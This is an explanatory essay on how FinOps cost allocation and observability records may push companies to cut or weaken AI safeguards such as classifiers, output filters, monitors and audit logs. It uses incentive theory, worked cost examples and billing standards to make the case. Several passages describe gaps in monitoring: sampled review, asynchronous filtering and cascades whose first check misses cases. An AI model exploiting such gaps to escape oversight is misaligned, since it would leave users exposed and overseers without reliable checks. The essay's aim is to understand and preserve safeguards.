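# How cost accounting and observability practices decide which AI safeguards survive

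## What safeguards cost to run and who counts the cost

An AI safeguard is a measure that runs with an AI system to prevent or detect harm. For example, classifiers sort text into harmful and harmless, output filters block or edit replies before the user reads them, monitors check many conversations for signs of misuse, and audit logs keep a record that investigators can consult after something goes wrong. Companies that build chatbots, coding assistants or customer-service agents on large language models usually run several of these at once.

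Safeguards use computing power, storage and time, and companies track all three. Finance staff use FinOps, the practice of tracking, allocating and managing what an organisation spends on cloud and AI services. The FinOps Foundation, the industry body for this practice, reports in *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* that 98 percent of respondents to its 2026 survey manage AI spending, up from 31 percent two years earlier. Engineers use observability, the practice of recording what a running system does through metrics, logs and traces. These records show a safeguard's expense and the delay it adds, but they may not show the harm it prevents. Teams that manage by them may therefore trim or drop safeguards without ever deciding that the protection was not worth the expense and delay.

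### The path of a request

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a language model rented from an AI provider. A customer asks about a refund.

The question first goes through an input check, a classifier that looks for abuse or for attempts to trick the assistant out of its instructions. The classifier is usually a second, smaller model that needs its own processor time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured 50 to 90 milliseconds on one graphics card for classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set a model's size. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business AWS rents out models, AWS charges for the check but not for the main model when a question is blocked, according to its *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. The check can therefore recover part of its cost,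 but only on the questions it blocks.

If the question passes, it goes to the main model together with the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions for its assistant. Providers bill this work in tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Output tokens usually cost three to five times as much as input tokens, and the system prompt counts as input on every call, as the FinOps Foundation points out. Part of that prompt may be a safeguard, such as a 300-token passage telling the assistant not to give medical advice. At an illustrative two dollars per million input tokens, that passage would cost $600 for every million calls, and this amount would be included in the total for input tokens rather than listed separately.

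The reply then goes through an output check. If this check blocks a reply on Bedrock, the shop pays for both checks and the discarded reply. Agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as write text, have more places to check. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four: the user's input, each tool call, each tool response, and the final output. An agent that makes five tool calls to settle one refund could go through twelve checks.

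The system also logs the question, the reply and the verdicts, which takes up storage and often incurs a fee from a company that hosts and searches logs. Staff or another model later review some of these conversations. Microsoft, for example, sells evaluations that run continuously on live traffic. A person can also review an action before the system takes it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes an agent that pauses before cancelling an order until a person approves. The customer waits for as long as that person takes.

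| Step | What it uses | Who sees the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Processor time, sometimes tokens; waiting time if the model has to hold off | Engineers, request by request; finance, if the provider prices the check separately |
| Main model | Tokens and most of the waiting time | Provider and finance, on the invoice; engineers, request by request |
| Output check | Processor time, sometimes tokens; waiting time if the reply has to hold off | As for the input check |
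| Log | Storage and vendors' fees | Finance, on a bill from the cloud or logging company |
| Later review | Tokens, processor time or staff hours | The team that runs the review |

The customer doesn't see these sums, only the wait and an occasional refusal. Some refusals are false positives, in which a safeguard flags or blocks a harmless request. These lose the shop goodwill or prompt a call to its help desk.

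### Measuring delay and compute

Latency is the time a user waits for a response. For a product with checks on both sides of the model, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives it as

$$L = T_{\text{pf}} + T_{\text{llm}} + T_{\text{rf}} + 2T_{\text{net}}$$

where the first three terms are the times of the prompt filter, the language model and the response filter, and the last is the network delay of reaching two filters that run as outside services. With 60 milliseconds for each filter, 900 for the model and 15 for each network delay, the customer waits 1,050 milliseconds, and the safeguards account for 150 of them. Real checks vary enormously: the paper cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn of conversation. Many products display a reply while the model is still writing it, and their engineers watch the time to first token, the wait until the first piece of text appears. An output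 check that holds back the opening words lengthens that wait, even if the whole reply finishes at nearly the same moment as before.

The formula assumes that the steps run one after another, but they can run at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, input checks in the company's toolkit for building agents run alongside the model by default, which hides their delay. But the model may already have used tokens or acted through a tool by the time a check raises an alarm.

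Safety overhead is the extra compute a safeguard uses, as a percentage of the compute the system would use without it. If answering takes 100 units of compute and checking takes another 5, the overhead is 5 percent. A company may instead publish the safeguards' share of its total compute, which is a smaller number. If that share is 20 percent, the overhead is 25 percent, because the system uses 20 units for checking for every 80 it uses for answering. Overhead also doesn't determine latency. A check that runs alongside the model adds compute but may add no waiting, while a tiny check on a distant server adds waiting even though it uses hardly any compute.

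To find out where the time went, engineers look at a trace, a timed record of one request made up of spans, one for each step. In an example from the *Observability primer* by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording such data, a request to load a web page passes through a gateway, a backend service and a database, and each produces a span. Safety checks produce spans too. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, every check that runs in NeMo Guardrails, the company's software for putting checks around a model, has its own span. Any call the check makes to a language model has another, with token counts where the provider supplies them. In one of the software's two engines, the check's span has a "stop" field only when the check blocks something. If a check lets 10,000 harmless requests through in a row, its spans record the time spent on each request but show no stops.

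### Dividing the bill

The basic operation in finance is cost allocation, which means assigning a shared bill to the teams, products or functions that caused it. The FinOps Foundation's *Allocation* gives the example of an invented company whose departments spend $1.2 million on cloud services in a month, plus $200,000 on shared items that include monitoring and security tools. The departments split the $200,000 in proportion to their cloud costs, so marketing, which spent $450,000, is assigned $75,000. Reporting that figure to marketing is called showback, and deducting it from marketing's budget is called chargeback. The FinOps Foundation's *Invoicing & Chargeback* treats the formal entry of the charge in the accounts as the main difference between the two.

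The allocation method affects how much a team saves by cutting shared spending. Marketing in this example would keep only 37.5 cents of each dollar it cut from the shared tools, because the rest of the saving would go to the other departments. Many organisations new to FinOps deliberately leave shared costs undivided and pay them from a central budget, which the Foundation calls "informed ignore". The product team then sees no cost for a monitoring tool.

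Finance staff and engineers also see the same check in very different levels of detail. A model provider's invoice breaks spending down at most by project, workspace or API key, the code that identifies a piece of software to the provider. Observability tools show individual requests but have only limited links to finance systems, according to the FinOps Foundation's comparison of tools. An engineer may therefore see how many milliseconds a check takes on every request, while the finance team sees one monthly total that doesn't separate the check's tokens from other usage. That total may leave out the cost of logging the check altogether. The Foundation counts observability among the surrounding costs that often make up 40 to 60 percent of spending on AI features that retrieve documents or act as agents, and none of those costs appear on the model provider's invoice.

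AI engineers use "guardrail" to mean a check on a model's inputs, outputs or actions, but in FinOps writing it usually means a spending limit or a similar rule. The FinOps Foundation's *Governance, Policy & Risk* defines guardrails broadly, as processes and constraints that make the approved route mandatory, such as approval workflows or automatic blocks. The foundation's guide to token costs lists approved models, a maximum number of tokens per request and a dollar threshold for formal procurement as "policy guardrails". A manager who asks for guardrails on an assistant could therefore get a harm filter or a budget cap, and a tight enough cap could leave no budget for a harm filter that uses tokens.

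### Safeguards trained into the model and safeguards added around it

Some safeguards don't add a separate step to handling a request. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests as part of its ordinary answering. The developer pays for that training before the product launches, so the invoice for running the product shows no cost for it. Companies commonly add separate checks as well. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two safety classifiers that anyone can download, describes training models to respond safely and then adding further layers of protection.

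Safeguards trained into a model may still use some compute. OpenAI's main reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have learned the company's safety policies and apply them during those steps. The steps use tokens, but the bill does not separate the tokens used to apply safety policies from those used to handle the user's request.

Probes are a different kind of borderline case. A probe is a small classifier that works on numbers the main model has already computed while processing the request. It is an added safeguard with its own code and can be switched off separately, but *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that it adds only about 4 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 90 for a separate classifier. The separate classifier is therefore the obvious target for a team looking for savings, since removing a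 probe would save very little and a refusal trained into the model is not a separate component that can be removed.

### Four claims to test

The argument that bookkeeping erodes safeguards rests on four claims:

1. Companies record the cost of a safeguard separately from the cost of the rest of the product.
2. They do not record its benefit in the same way.
3. Teams act on what they record.
4. Teams therefore remove or weaken the safeguard.

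The argument needs all four premises, and any of them can fail. If a check's cost is folded into a total for tokens, finance staff can't single it out, though engineers may still single out the delay it adds. A count of blocked requests is a partial measure of benefit, but it includes some false positives and doesn't show what harm the correct blocks prevented. Teams may respond to measured costs, as economists who study incentives would expect, or they may answer to a law, a contract or a security department. A team that does respond to costs may find a cheaper way to run the same protection. Public accounts of companies dropping AI safeguards to save money are rare, so much of the case relies on vendors' assertions and analogies with older security measures, which are weaker evidence than a documented removal.

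Providers sometimes prevent customers from removing a safeguard. Microsoft, for example, applies its filters by default and lets only approved customers turn them off. But a team can also weaken a safeguard without removing it, for instance by checking only one conversation in a hundred. That saves about 99 percent of the cost of checking and leaves nearly all harmful conversations unexamined.

Bedrock normally scans each piece of a reply before sending it to the user, but it also has an asynchronous mode, which AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes. In this mode, Bedrock sends the text immediately and scans it afterward, cutting off the rest of the reply if it finds a problem. The added delay falls to zero, but the user may already have read the harmful part, and a trace would show only the gain in speed.

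A team may also switch to a smaller checking model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites an effort that shrank a guard model from 7 billion parameters to 67 million to reach an acceptable delay, at some loss of safety. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, report that checking models that reason step by step clearly outperform simple classifiers but use too much time and too many tokens for products with heavy traffic. A faster check is not always weaker, however. Their own model reasons in internal numbers instead of written text, and it matched the accuracy of an explicit reasoner at 12.9 times the speed. *RealGuard* (2026) compared checking models of 8 billion parameters and reported a fall in delay from 792 to 57 milliseconds, while the accuracy score on user requests rose slightly, from 81.0 to 82.8 out of 100.

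Much the same is true of a cascade, in which a check that needs little computing screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs much more. OpenAI uses a cascade for biology and self-harm. This saves a great deal of computing, but safety depends on the first check because the second never examines what the first misses.

Finally, a provider can turn a safeguard off by default. An earlier version of Google's documentation for Gemini, its family of models, set the adjustable filters to block content with a medium or high probability of harm unless a developer chose otherwise. Google's *Safety settings* now lists the default as Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models, though developers cannot disable protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children. Google's stated reason is the model's "inherent safety", meaning its trained-in behaviour, and it does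 not mention cost. The change supports the part of the fourth claim about safeguards going from on to off by default, but it gives no evidence that cost records were the cause.

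## Why teams might cut what they can measure

The claim that teams act on what they record has a basis in the economics of incentives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. When a team runs an AI product, its work to keep cost and delay down is measured, but its work to prevent harm is not.

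### The multitask model

An employer hires a worker who divides effort between two tasks. The worker puts effort $t_1$ into the first and $t_2$ into the second, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$ in time and fatigue. The employer gains $B(t_1, t_2)$ but can measure only the first task, and only with some random error $\varepsilon$, which has variance $\sigma^2$:

$$x = t_1 + \varepsilon$$

The wage is $\beta + \alpha x$, where $\beta$ is a fixed salary and $\alpha$ is the reward for each unit of measured performance. If $r$ stands for how much the worker dislikes risk, the job is worth this much to the worker:

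$$\beta + \alpha t_1 - C(t_1, t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2} r \alpha^2 \sigma^2$$

The last term is the loss from unpredictable pay. Subscripts on $B$ and $C$ show rates of change, so $C_1$ is the rate at which cost rises with effort on the first task. The worker does best where $C_1 = \alpha$ and $C_2 = 0$, so the worker does the unmeasured task only until more of it would be a burden. That level of effort can be well above zero, because people take some pleasure in their work.

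Now suppose the employer raises $\alpha$. The worker puts more effort into the measured task. If the two tasks compete for the same time or attention, this makes effort on the unmeasured task more burdensome ($C_{12}$ is positive), and the worker does less of it. Each extra unit of $t_1$ displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of $t_2$. Taking this into account, the reward that gives employer and worker the largest joint gain is

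$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The numerator is the value of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator shrinks the reward when the measurement is noisy or the worker dislikes risk. The best reward is therefore positive only if $B_1$ exceeds $B_2 C_{12}/C_{22}$. If the two are equal, the best reward is zero, even when the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

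As an invented example, suppose that an extra hour of cost-cutting is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of safety work, and that neither noise nor risk matters. If safety work is worth $150 an hour, the best reward for an hour of cost-cutting is $25. If safety work is worth $200 an hour, the best reward is zero.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a well-informed employer foresees the neglect and weakens the reward. Safeguards erode only if the company rewards savings more strongly than the formula allows, perhaps because its accounts show the value of the savings but not of the safety work. The model also lets an employer impose rules where performance is hard to measure, so a company could forbid product teams to switch off checks. Alternatively, the employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, so a company could move the checks to a security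 team with its own budget.

The trade-off may be more severe for safeguards than for teaching. A teacher neglects creative thinking for lack of time, but deleting a check takes a team almost no effort, and the deletion itself produces the measured saving.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the model at five Chinese manufacturers of electronics and clocks. They offered workers bonuses for quantity, worth about 40 percent of base pay, and secretly had inspectors check the quality of each item. Across 126 workers, productivity rose by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent. The rise in defects was clear only among workers on a flat hourly wage. Workers already paid per item had less room to speed up. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, where managers could see the quality of the work, the researchers found no sign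 that a bonus for quantity lowered it. By analogy, a team whose managers can see what a check catches should be less likely to cut it.

### Why prevention earns little credit

Managers may also misjudge what prevention is worth. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. They treat a factory's capability as a stock that maintenance and training build up and that decays without them. A supervisor who skips maintenance gains production time at once, but capability declines slowly, so there is a "grace period" when output is higher and maintenance costs are lower.

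Managers can draw the wrong lesson from that period. In one of the paper's examples, they demand the equivalent of six more productive hours per person each week. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting training and process improvement. Managers see only that output has risen by six hours' worth, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure threefold. When capability later falls, the cause is months or years in the past, so they blame the workers and apply more pressure. Promotions go to people who rescue troubled projects. As an engineer at a car company told the researchers, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened." FinOps practitioners describe a similar problem.

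Removing an AI safeguard, like cutting machine maintenance, brings an immediate saving and a delayed risk. A safeguard against a rare and severe harm may never produce records that show its value, but machines break often enough for maintenance to do so. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, staff began a maintenance programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, which managers tolerated because a simulation game had prepared them for it. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. At the chemical company Du Pont, plants that adopted a similar programme cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 percent, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7 percent.

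### The alignment tax

AI researchers have their own term for the cost of safety. An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, separated three kinds:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model.
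- A development tax is the researchers' time, compute and human feedback that alignment requires.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is ready for release.

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra compute a model needs to recover its lost performance. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. If it writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 percent, because it writes three extra answers on each of those tasks. (Leike's post gives 40 percent, which also counts the original answer.) Leike argued that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who rent models can easily switch to a cheaper supplier.

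The development and time-to-deployment taxes arise before launch, whereas performance taxes, false positives and the overhead of separate safety checks recur for as long as the product runs. Leike counts the restrictions on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as a performance tax because they blocked some legitimate uses. Less restricted rivals spread more widely, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

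The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions over answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluating language models, therefore recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that one must reduce the other.

According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between persuading people to accept the tax and reducing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reduces it by using a probe on the main model's own computations as the check. This takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while separate guard models need nearly 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) assumes that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques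 that are simple to add and reduce capability only slightly. That is plausible, but the claim that developers behave this way needs evidence.

### Removing a check: an illustrative example

Suppose that a check costs $10,000 a month and prevents a 1 percent monthly chance of a $2 million loss. These figures are illustrative. Removing the check saves $120,000 a year. It also exposes the company to an expected loss of $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year, so on average removal costs twice what it saves. Yet the chance of getting through the first year without a loss is

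$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.886$$

If 100 teams removed such a check, they would together save $12 million in a year but suffer 12 losses on average, worth $24 million. About 89 of the teams would have no loss that year, so their accounts would show only the saving. After three years, about 70 percent would still have had no loss.

The check pays for itself if it prevents a monthly risk of more than 0.5 percent. Without the check, a team facing a risk of exactly 0.5 percent has a 94 percent chance of a year without losses, compared with 89 percent if the risk is 1 percent. A year without losses therefore barely helps the team distinguish a check worth twice its cost from one that only breaks even. The team would need other evidence, such as incidents at similar companies, simulated attacks, or a careful review of what the check blocks.

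The example also assumes that the team that removes the check bears the loss. If the loss falls on users or another department, even a team that knows the risk exactly saves $120,000 and loses nothing.

### Three objections

Some safeguards are not worth their cost, and a team that removes one may be making a good decision. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that computer users who ignore security advice behave rationally, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm they would suffer from attacks. Under the Gordon-Loeb model of security spending, it generally isn't economical to spend more than 37 percent of the expected loss from a breach (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007). The check in the example costs 50 percent of the expected loss. However, the limit depends on how quickly extra spending is assumed to reduce risk, and it can rise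 to 100 percent under other assumptions. It also applies to a company that can buy protection in any amount. A team that can only keep the check or remove it still gains $120,000 a year on average by keeping it, though it would do well to look for a smaller version.

*Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) studied US coal mines after regulators cited them for flagrant safety violations, which carried penalties of up to $220,000 each. Injuries fell by 20 percent and productivity fell by 6 percent. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the costs saved through fewer injuries.

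But that calculation needs an estimate of the benefit as well as the cost. A team that records only costs will tend to cut its most expensive check, even if other checks are less useful. The users in Herley's argument bore both the effort of security and the losses from attacks, whereas an AI company may keep the savings while its users suffer the harm. So the objection justifies removing some checks, but it gives no reason to expect teams to choose the right ones.

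Another objection is that professional norms, liability and law protect work that nobody measures, and there is some evidence for this. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel report that injury rates were about 12 percent higher at US companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at other companies. The difference was smaller in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts. Outside pressure seems to protect safety work, but companies with little of it had more injuries when profits were tight. An AI safeguard would need similar backing from a regulator, a customer's contract or a security department.

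Accounts can also work in safety's favour. A US law of 2010 required mine owners registered with the securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports, where investors would see them, although the mine-safety agency already published those records online. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these owners' mines with others and found that safety citations fell by 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and labour productivity by about 0.9 percent. This is good evidence that managers respond to what their accounts show, though the pressure here came from shareholders rather than a monthly cloud bill.

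Pressure to produce also seems to matter more than a shortage of money. Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says* describes research showing that high demand leads mines to put production before safety. When the high demand is at a sister mine instead, the extra revenue reduces injuries. That fits the multitask model, in which rewarding output causes neglect.

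The last objection is that a safeguard can disappear because nobody records its cost. The managers Repenning and Sterman studied did not see the cuts in training and process improvement, and workers had reason to hide them. A safeguard can also stop working without anyone deciding to remove it, as a network monitor did at the credit bureau Equifax. Leaving a safeguard's cost unrecorded therefore does not protect it from neglect. The remedy for neglect is to record whether the safeguard is running, so that someone can notice when it stops. A company can do this without singling out the safeguard's cost, which would give someone a reason to remove it.

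### What each view predicts

These views lead to different expectations about which safeguards go and what brings them back.

| View | Safeguards most likely to go | What would bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| Teams cut the costs they record | Those with a separate charge or a visible delay, even if the risk is high | A lower cost, or accounts that no longer charge it to the team |
| Teams weigh cost against benefit | Those that cost more than the harm they prevent | A lower cost, or evidence of a higher risk |
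| Norms, liability and law protect safeguards | Those that no rule, contract or professional duty covers | A new obligation |
| Unwatched safeguards lapse | Those whose operation nobody checks | An incident or audit that reveals the gap |

A safeguard that disappears when it is expensive and returns when it is cheap fits both of the first two rows, because a lower price also makes a check better value. Cases where the risk changed but the cost did not are more informative, as are cases where only the reporting changed. Showback would be a clean test, since it changes only what a team sees. If teams then dropped valuable checks, the accounts would be the likely cause, but if they dropped only checks of little value, showback would have helped them choose sensibly.

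Written records can also help show why a safeguard disappeared. A team that weighed the risk should have left some estimate of it, while a team that looked only at its dashboard may have recorded only dollars or milliseconds. If the safeguard simply lapsed, there will be no recorded decision to remove it.

Christiano's option of making the safeguard cheaper is compatible with all of these views. A team that sees the cost of a check but isn't allowed to remove it has a strong reason to redesign it. Redesign should therefore be most common where the cost is visible and an outside obligation requires the check, and removal where the cost is visible but no obligation exists.

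## What AI cost reports show and leave out

FinOps practitioners publish a lot about how companies account for AI spending, including an annual survey, guidance on AI bills and a shared standard for billing data. Little of it is directly about safeguards. It is mainly relevant to the first two claims, that companies record a safeguard's cost separately and that they do not record its benefit in the same way.

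### What practitioners report

The broadest source is the FinOps Foundation's sixth annual survey, *State of FinOps 2026* (2026). Its 1,192 respondents represent more than $83 billion in yearly cloud spending, and 47 percent of responses came from organisations with at least 10,000 employees. The survey reports that 98 percent manage AI spending, up from 63 percent in 2025, but this figure rests on 693 answers. It may also include teams that only planned to start, because one chart gives the question as what the team manages "today and in the next 12 months". Teams that manage AI spending don't necessarily see what it consists of. Respondents' main difficulties with AI were seeing the costs, assigning them to business units and working out what the spending was worth.

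Asked to name a tool feature that does not yet exist, practitioners in the survey most often requested finer monitoring of AI spending, by tokens, model requests and use of graphics processors. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Tokenomics Foundation, with 30 members, to set standards for the economics of AI. The new foundation's own survey found a similar demand the following month. According to the FinOps Foundation, 23 percent of respondents wanted more transparent and detailed data from model providers, and only 4 percent wanted lower prices. If tools improve in this direction, a check that calls a language model will be easier to find in the accounts, but counts of tokens and requests will still not show what the check prevented.

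Many organisations also told the FinOps Foundation that they must pay for new AI projects out of savings on existing technology, though the report gives no percentage. The easy savings are often already gone. One practitioner said they had dealt with the "big rocks" of waste and now faced many smaller opportunities that take more effort. A safety classifier is the kind of small recurring charge that people looking for those savings could target.

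A classifier that costs $8,000 a month, or $96,000 a year, would be a very small item. The 1,192 respondents' $83 billion in cloud spending averages about $70 million each, and the classifier would be about 0.14 percent of that. (The average is rough, since a few huge spenders pull it up and several respondents may work for the same organisation.) A central finance team has larger costs to examine first. A team whose own budget is small enough for $8,000 to matter is more likely to have a reason to notice the classifier.

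FinOps practitioners also face a version of the problem that Repenning and Sterman found in factories. A developer who designs a service to run at low cost from the start has no saving to show, because the wasteful version never ran. "Once you fix it, it's gone," said one survey respondent, who asked how to give developers credit for such work. Proposals include counting it in performance reviews, setting aside a budget for awards, and reducing the internal charges of teams that keep their unit costs low. Reducing charges would strengthen the reward for measured savings, and in the multitask model such a reward draws effort away from unmeasured work.

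The practitioner was talking about avoided spending. Avoided harm is even harder to credit, because an accountant can price a wasteful design and compare it with a cheaper one but has no standard price for an incident that didn't happen. The remark therefore supports the second claim only by analogy, and it isn't evidence that any FinOps team has cut a safeguard.

Another respondent, at a technology company, wrote that the company was putting speed to market first, "so we are limiting guardrails not to slow down innovation and progress". Because this was a comment about rising AI investment in a FinOps survey, "guardrails" probably means spending limits, in which case the company was loosening control of its costs. If the respondent did mean harm filters, the stated reason for limiting them was speed to market, not the cost of running them. Either way, the comment doesn't show a company dropping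 a safeguard because of its accounts.

### From one invoice to many teams

A company has to add its own information to divide a model provider's invoice among its teams. The FinOps Foundation describes three ways to do this.

The simplest method relies on API keys. The company assigns each key to one team and one application, names an owner, and adds up the spending by key. If a shop's assistant and its safety check share a key, their tokens are combined into one total, so the check needs its own key to appear on a separate line. The Foundation advises companies to include the team, application and environment (such as live or test) in the key's name. That name may still not show that the key belongs to a safety check.

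Providers also have their own features for tracking usage and costs. Amazon Bedrock lets customers attach tags that carry through to the cloud bill, OpenAI ties API keys to projects, and Anthropic reports usage by workspace. A company could set up a project or workspace solely for safety checks. But each feature works only within one provider and with the categories that provider supports.

The most detailed method uses a proxy, a program that every model call passes through on its way to the provider. The proxy can label each call with the user, application, feature, environment and cost centre, and the company can add its own labels. If the company adds a label for checks, the proxy could separate the cost of checking a reply from the cost of writing it.

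Cruder methods can badly misstate what a check costs. The FinOps Foundation's *How to Build a Generative AI Cost and Usage Tracker* notes that counting requests gives the word "hello" the same weight as the complete works of Shakespeare, about 1.2 million tokens. A check that reads one short question would appear to cost as much as the model that writes the long answer. Teams that label their own usage can also mislabel it, by mistake or, as the paper puts it, "to fly under the radar".

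Even an accurate record of tokens leaves out much of the cost. The Foundation estimates that 40 to 60 percent of spending on many AI features goes to surrounding costs, including retrieval databases, the software that coordinates the steps, caches, data transfer and observability. If a feature's model bill is $10,000 a month, the surrounding systems cost a further $6,667 at 40 percent of the total, or $15,000 at 60 percent. The Foundation cites no data for this range, so it is best read as practitioners' experience.

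These costs come from cloud and software bills, and most of them never pass through the proxy. The Foundation therefore recommends collecting both streams of data and joining them by application. A company that collects only the proxy data will see a check that calls a rented language model, but may miss a classifier that runs on its own processors and the logs that both checks produce. The Foundation warns that incomplete figures can lead companies to cut token spending when they could save more elsewhere. What a company counts can also make one safeguard look expensive and another free, regardless of how much protection each provides.

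More detailed records also create more data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that measuring the cost of running models requires tracking each user, session and request, and the volume of those records is itself a difficulty. A company may reasonably decide that a check adding a few percent to the bill isn't worth recording separately.

### The same classifier in three sets of accounts

An invented example illustrates the effect of allocation. A company runs a safety classifier on rented processors for a fixed $8,000 a month, and five product teams send their traffic through it.

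In the first version, the company merges the $8,000 into platform overhead, which the central platform team pays. The product teams aren't charged, so they have no financial reason to object. The platform team can save the whole $8,000 by switching the classifier off, and it probably controls the switch. But if its report shows only a total for shared computing, it first has to find the classifier's cost within that total. The platform team is most likely to switch the classifier off when its manager must meet a savings target and someone else is responsible for incidents in the products.

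In the second version, the company divides the cost evenly among the five teams, at $1,600 each. If teams can opt out, the first to leave saves $1,600, but the company saves nothing because the processors still run. The other four then pay $2,000 each. If a second team leaves, the remaining three pay $2,667 each, and if a third leaves, the last two pay $4,000 each. Each departure gives the remaining teams a stronger reason to leave. If every team must pay whether or not it uses the classifier, leaving saves nothing, and a team can gain only by persuading the company to shut the classifier down for everyone.

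An even split also ignores how much each team uses. The FinOps Foundation notes that dividing the charge for reserved model capacity by the number of users can be unfair to light users. A team that sends 2 percent of the traffic would pay $1,600, when its share based on use would be $160. That team has the strongest reason to leave the arrangement, even if its traffic is the riskiest of the five.

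In the third version, the company charges the whole $8,000 to one feature, perhaps because it bought the classifier for that feature. If the feature otherwise costs $20,000 a month, its reported cost rises to $28,000, and its manager can cut that figure by 29 percent by removing the classifier. Of the three versions, this one gives a manager the strongest incentive to remove it. But this manager is also best placed to find out what the classifier catches, and may decide to keep it or look for a cheaper one, especially if responsible for incidents as well as costs.

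| How the accounts treat the $8,000 | Who has a reason to cut it | Monthly saving in that team's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into platform overhead | The platform team, if it must reduce its total | $8,000 |
| Divided evenly among five teams | Any team that can opt out | $1,600 at first, more as others leave |
| Charged to one feature | The feature's team | $8,000, or 29 percent of the feature's cost |

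The classifier costs the company the same amount in each case, and removing it altogether creates the same risk. It is probably safest when all five teams share the cost, because no team can save much by removing it or remove it alone. FinOps guidance tends to move companies away from that arrangement. The FinOps Foundation recommends starting with a basic view of spending, reporting costs to each team within three to nine months, and then charging them to team budgets where the organisation is ready. The reasoning is sound. The Foundation's *FinOps for AI* explains that when costs sit in a shared pool, the teams that generate most of them have no incentive to economise. But charging teams for their costs encourages them to cut safeguards as well as waste, unless the company treats safeguards separately.

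Cost reports can also show a saving that doesn't exist. Some providers sell reserved capacity for a fixed fee, and the Foundation's guide to tracking costs gives an AWS price of $29,462.40 a month for an older Claude model. If a safety check used a tenth of the tokens on that capacity, dividing the fee by usage would assign about $2,946 to the check. Removing the check would leave the bill unchanged and shift that amount to the other users of the capacity. The company would save money only if it could then reserve less capacity or put the freed capacity to good use.

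### The standard for billing data

FOCUS, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, is an open standard that puts bills from different providers into the same columns. The current version, 1.4, came out in June 2026. FOCUS's *Cost and Usage* lists the 65 columns in its main dataset, including those for prices, discounts, accounts, regions and services. None of them records whether a charge paid for safety. If one did, companies could compare their safety spending across providers and over time.

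A few columns come close to showing what a charge was for. The FOCUS standard requires a Charge Description, which it describes as a summary of the charge's "purpose and price". But the provider supplies this description, and may know only that it sold a million tokens, not that the customer used them to screen messages for threats. Another column, SKU Meter, names the function being measured. For example, a storage service may meter encryption separately from storage. A safety check could appear in the same way if the provider priced it separately, as some do.

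The service categories are less helpful. Each service has a single category based on its primary purpose, according to FOCUS's *Service Category*. At the next level of detail, FOCUS's *Service Subcategory* mentions content moderation under "Bots", along with customer service and data collection. A moderation service could therefore share a label with the chatbot it moderates. A general-purpose language model that judges another model's replies would probably count as generative AI, like the model it judges.

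Where the provider supports tags, a customer can fill the gap by tagging certain charges as safety spending. The standard has a place for such a tag but doesn't require one. The sample database in the Foundation's guide to tracking AI costs has the same gap, storing each request's key, model, token counts, time and cost but not its purpose. The guide also advises against keeping prompts and replies in the cost database for long, because they may be sensitive and cost money to store. That is sensible for privacy, but it means people reading the cost records can't look up what a check blocked. The guide suggests asking the security team, which may already have the text.

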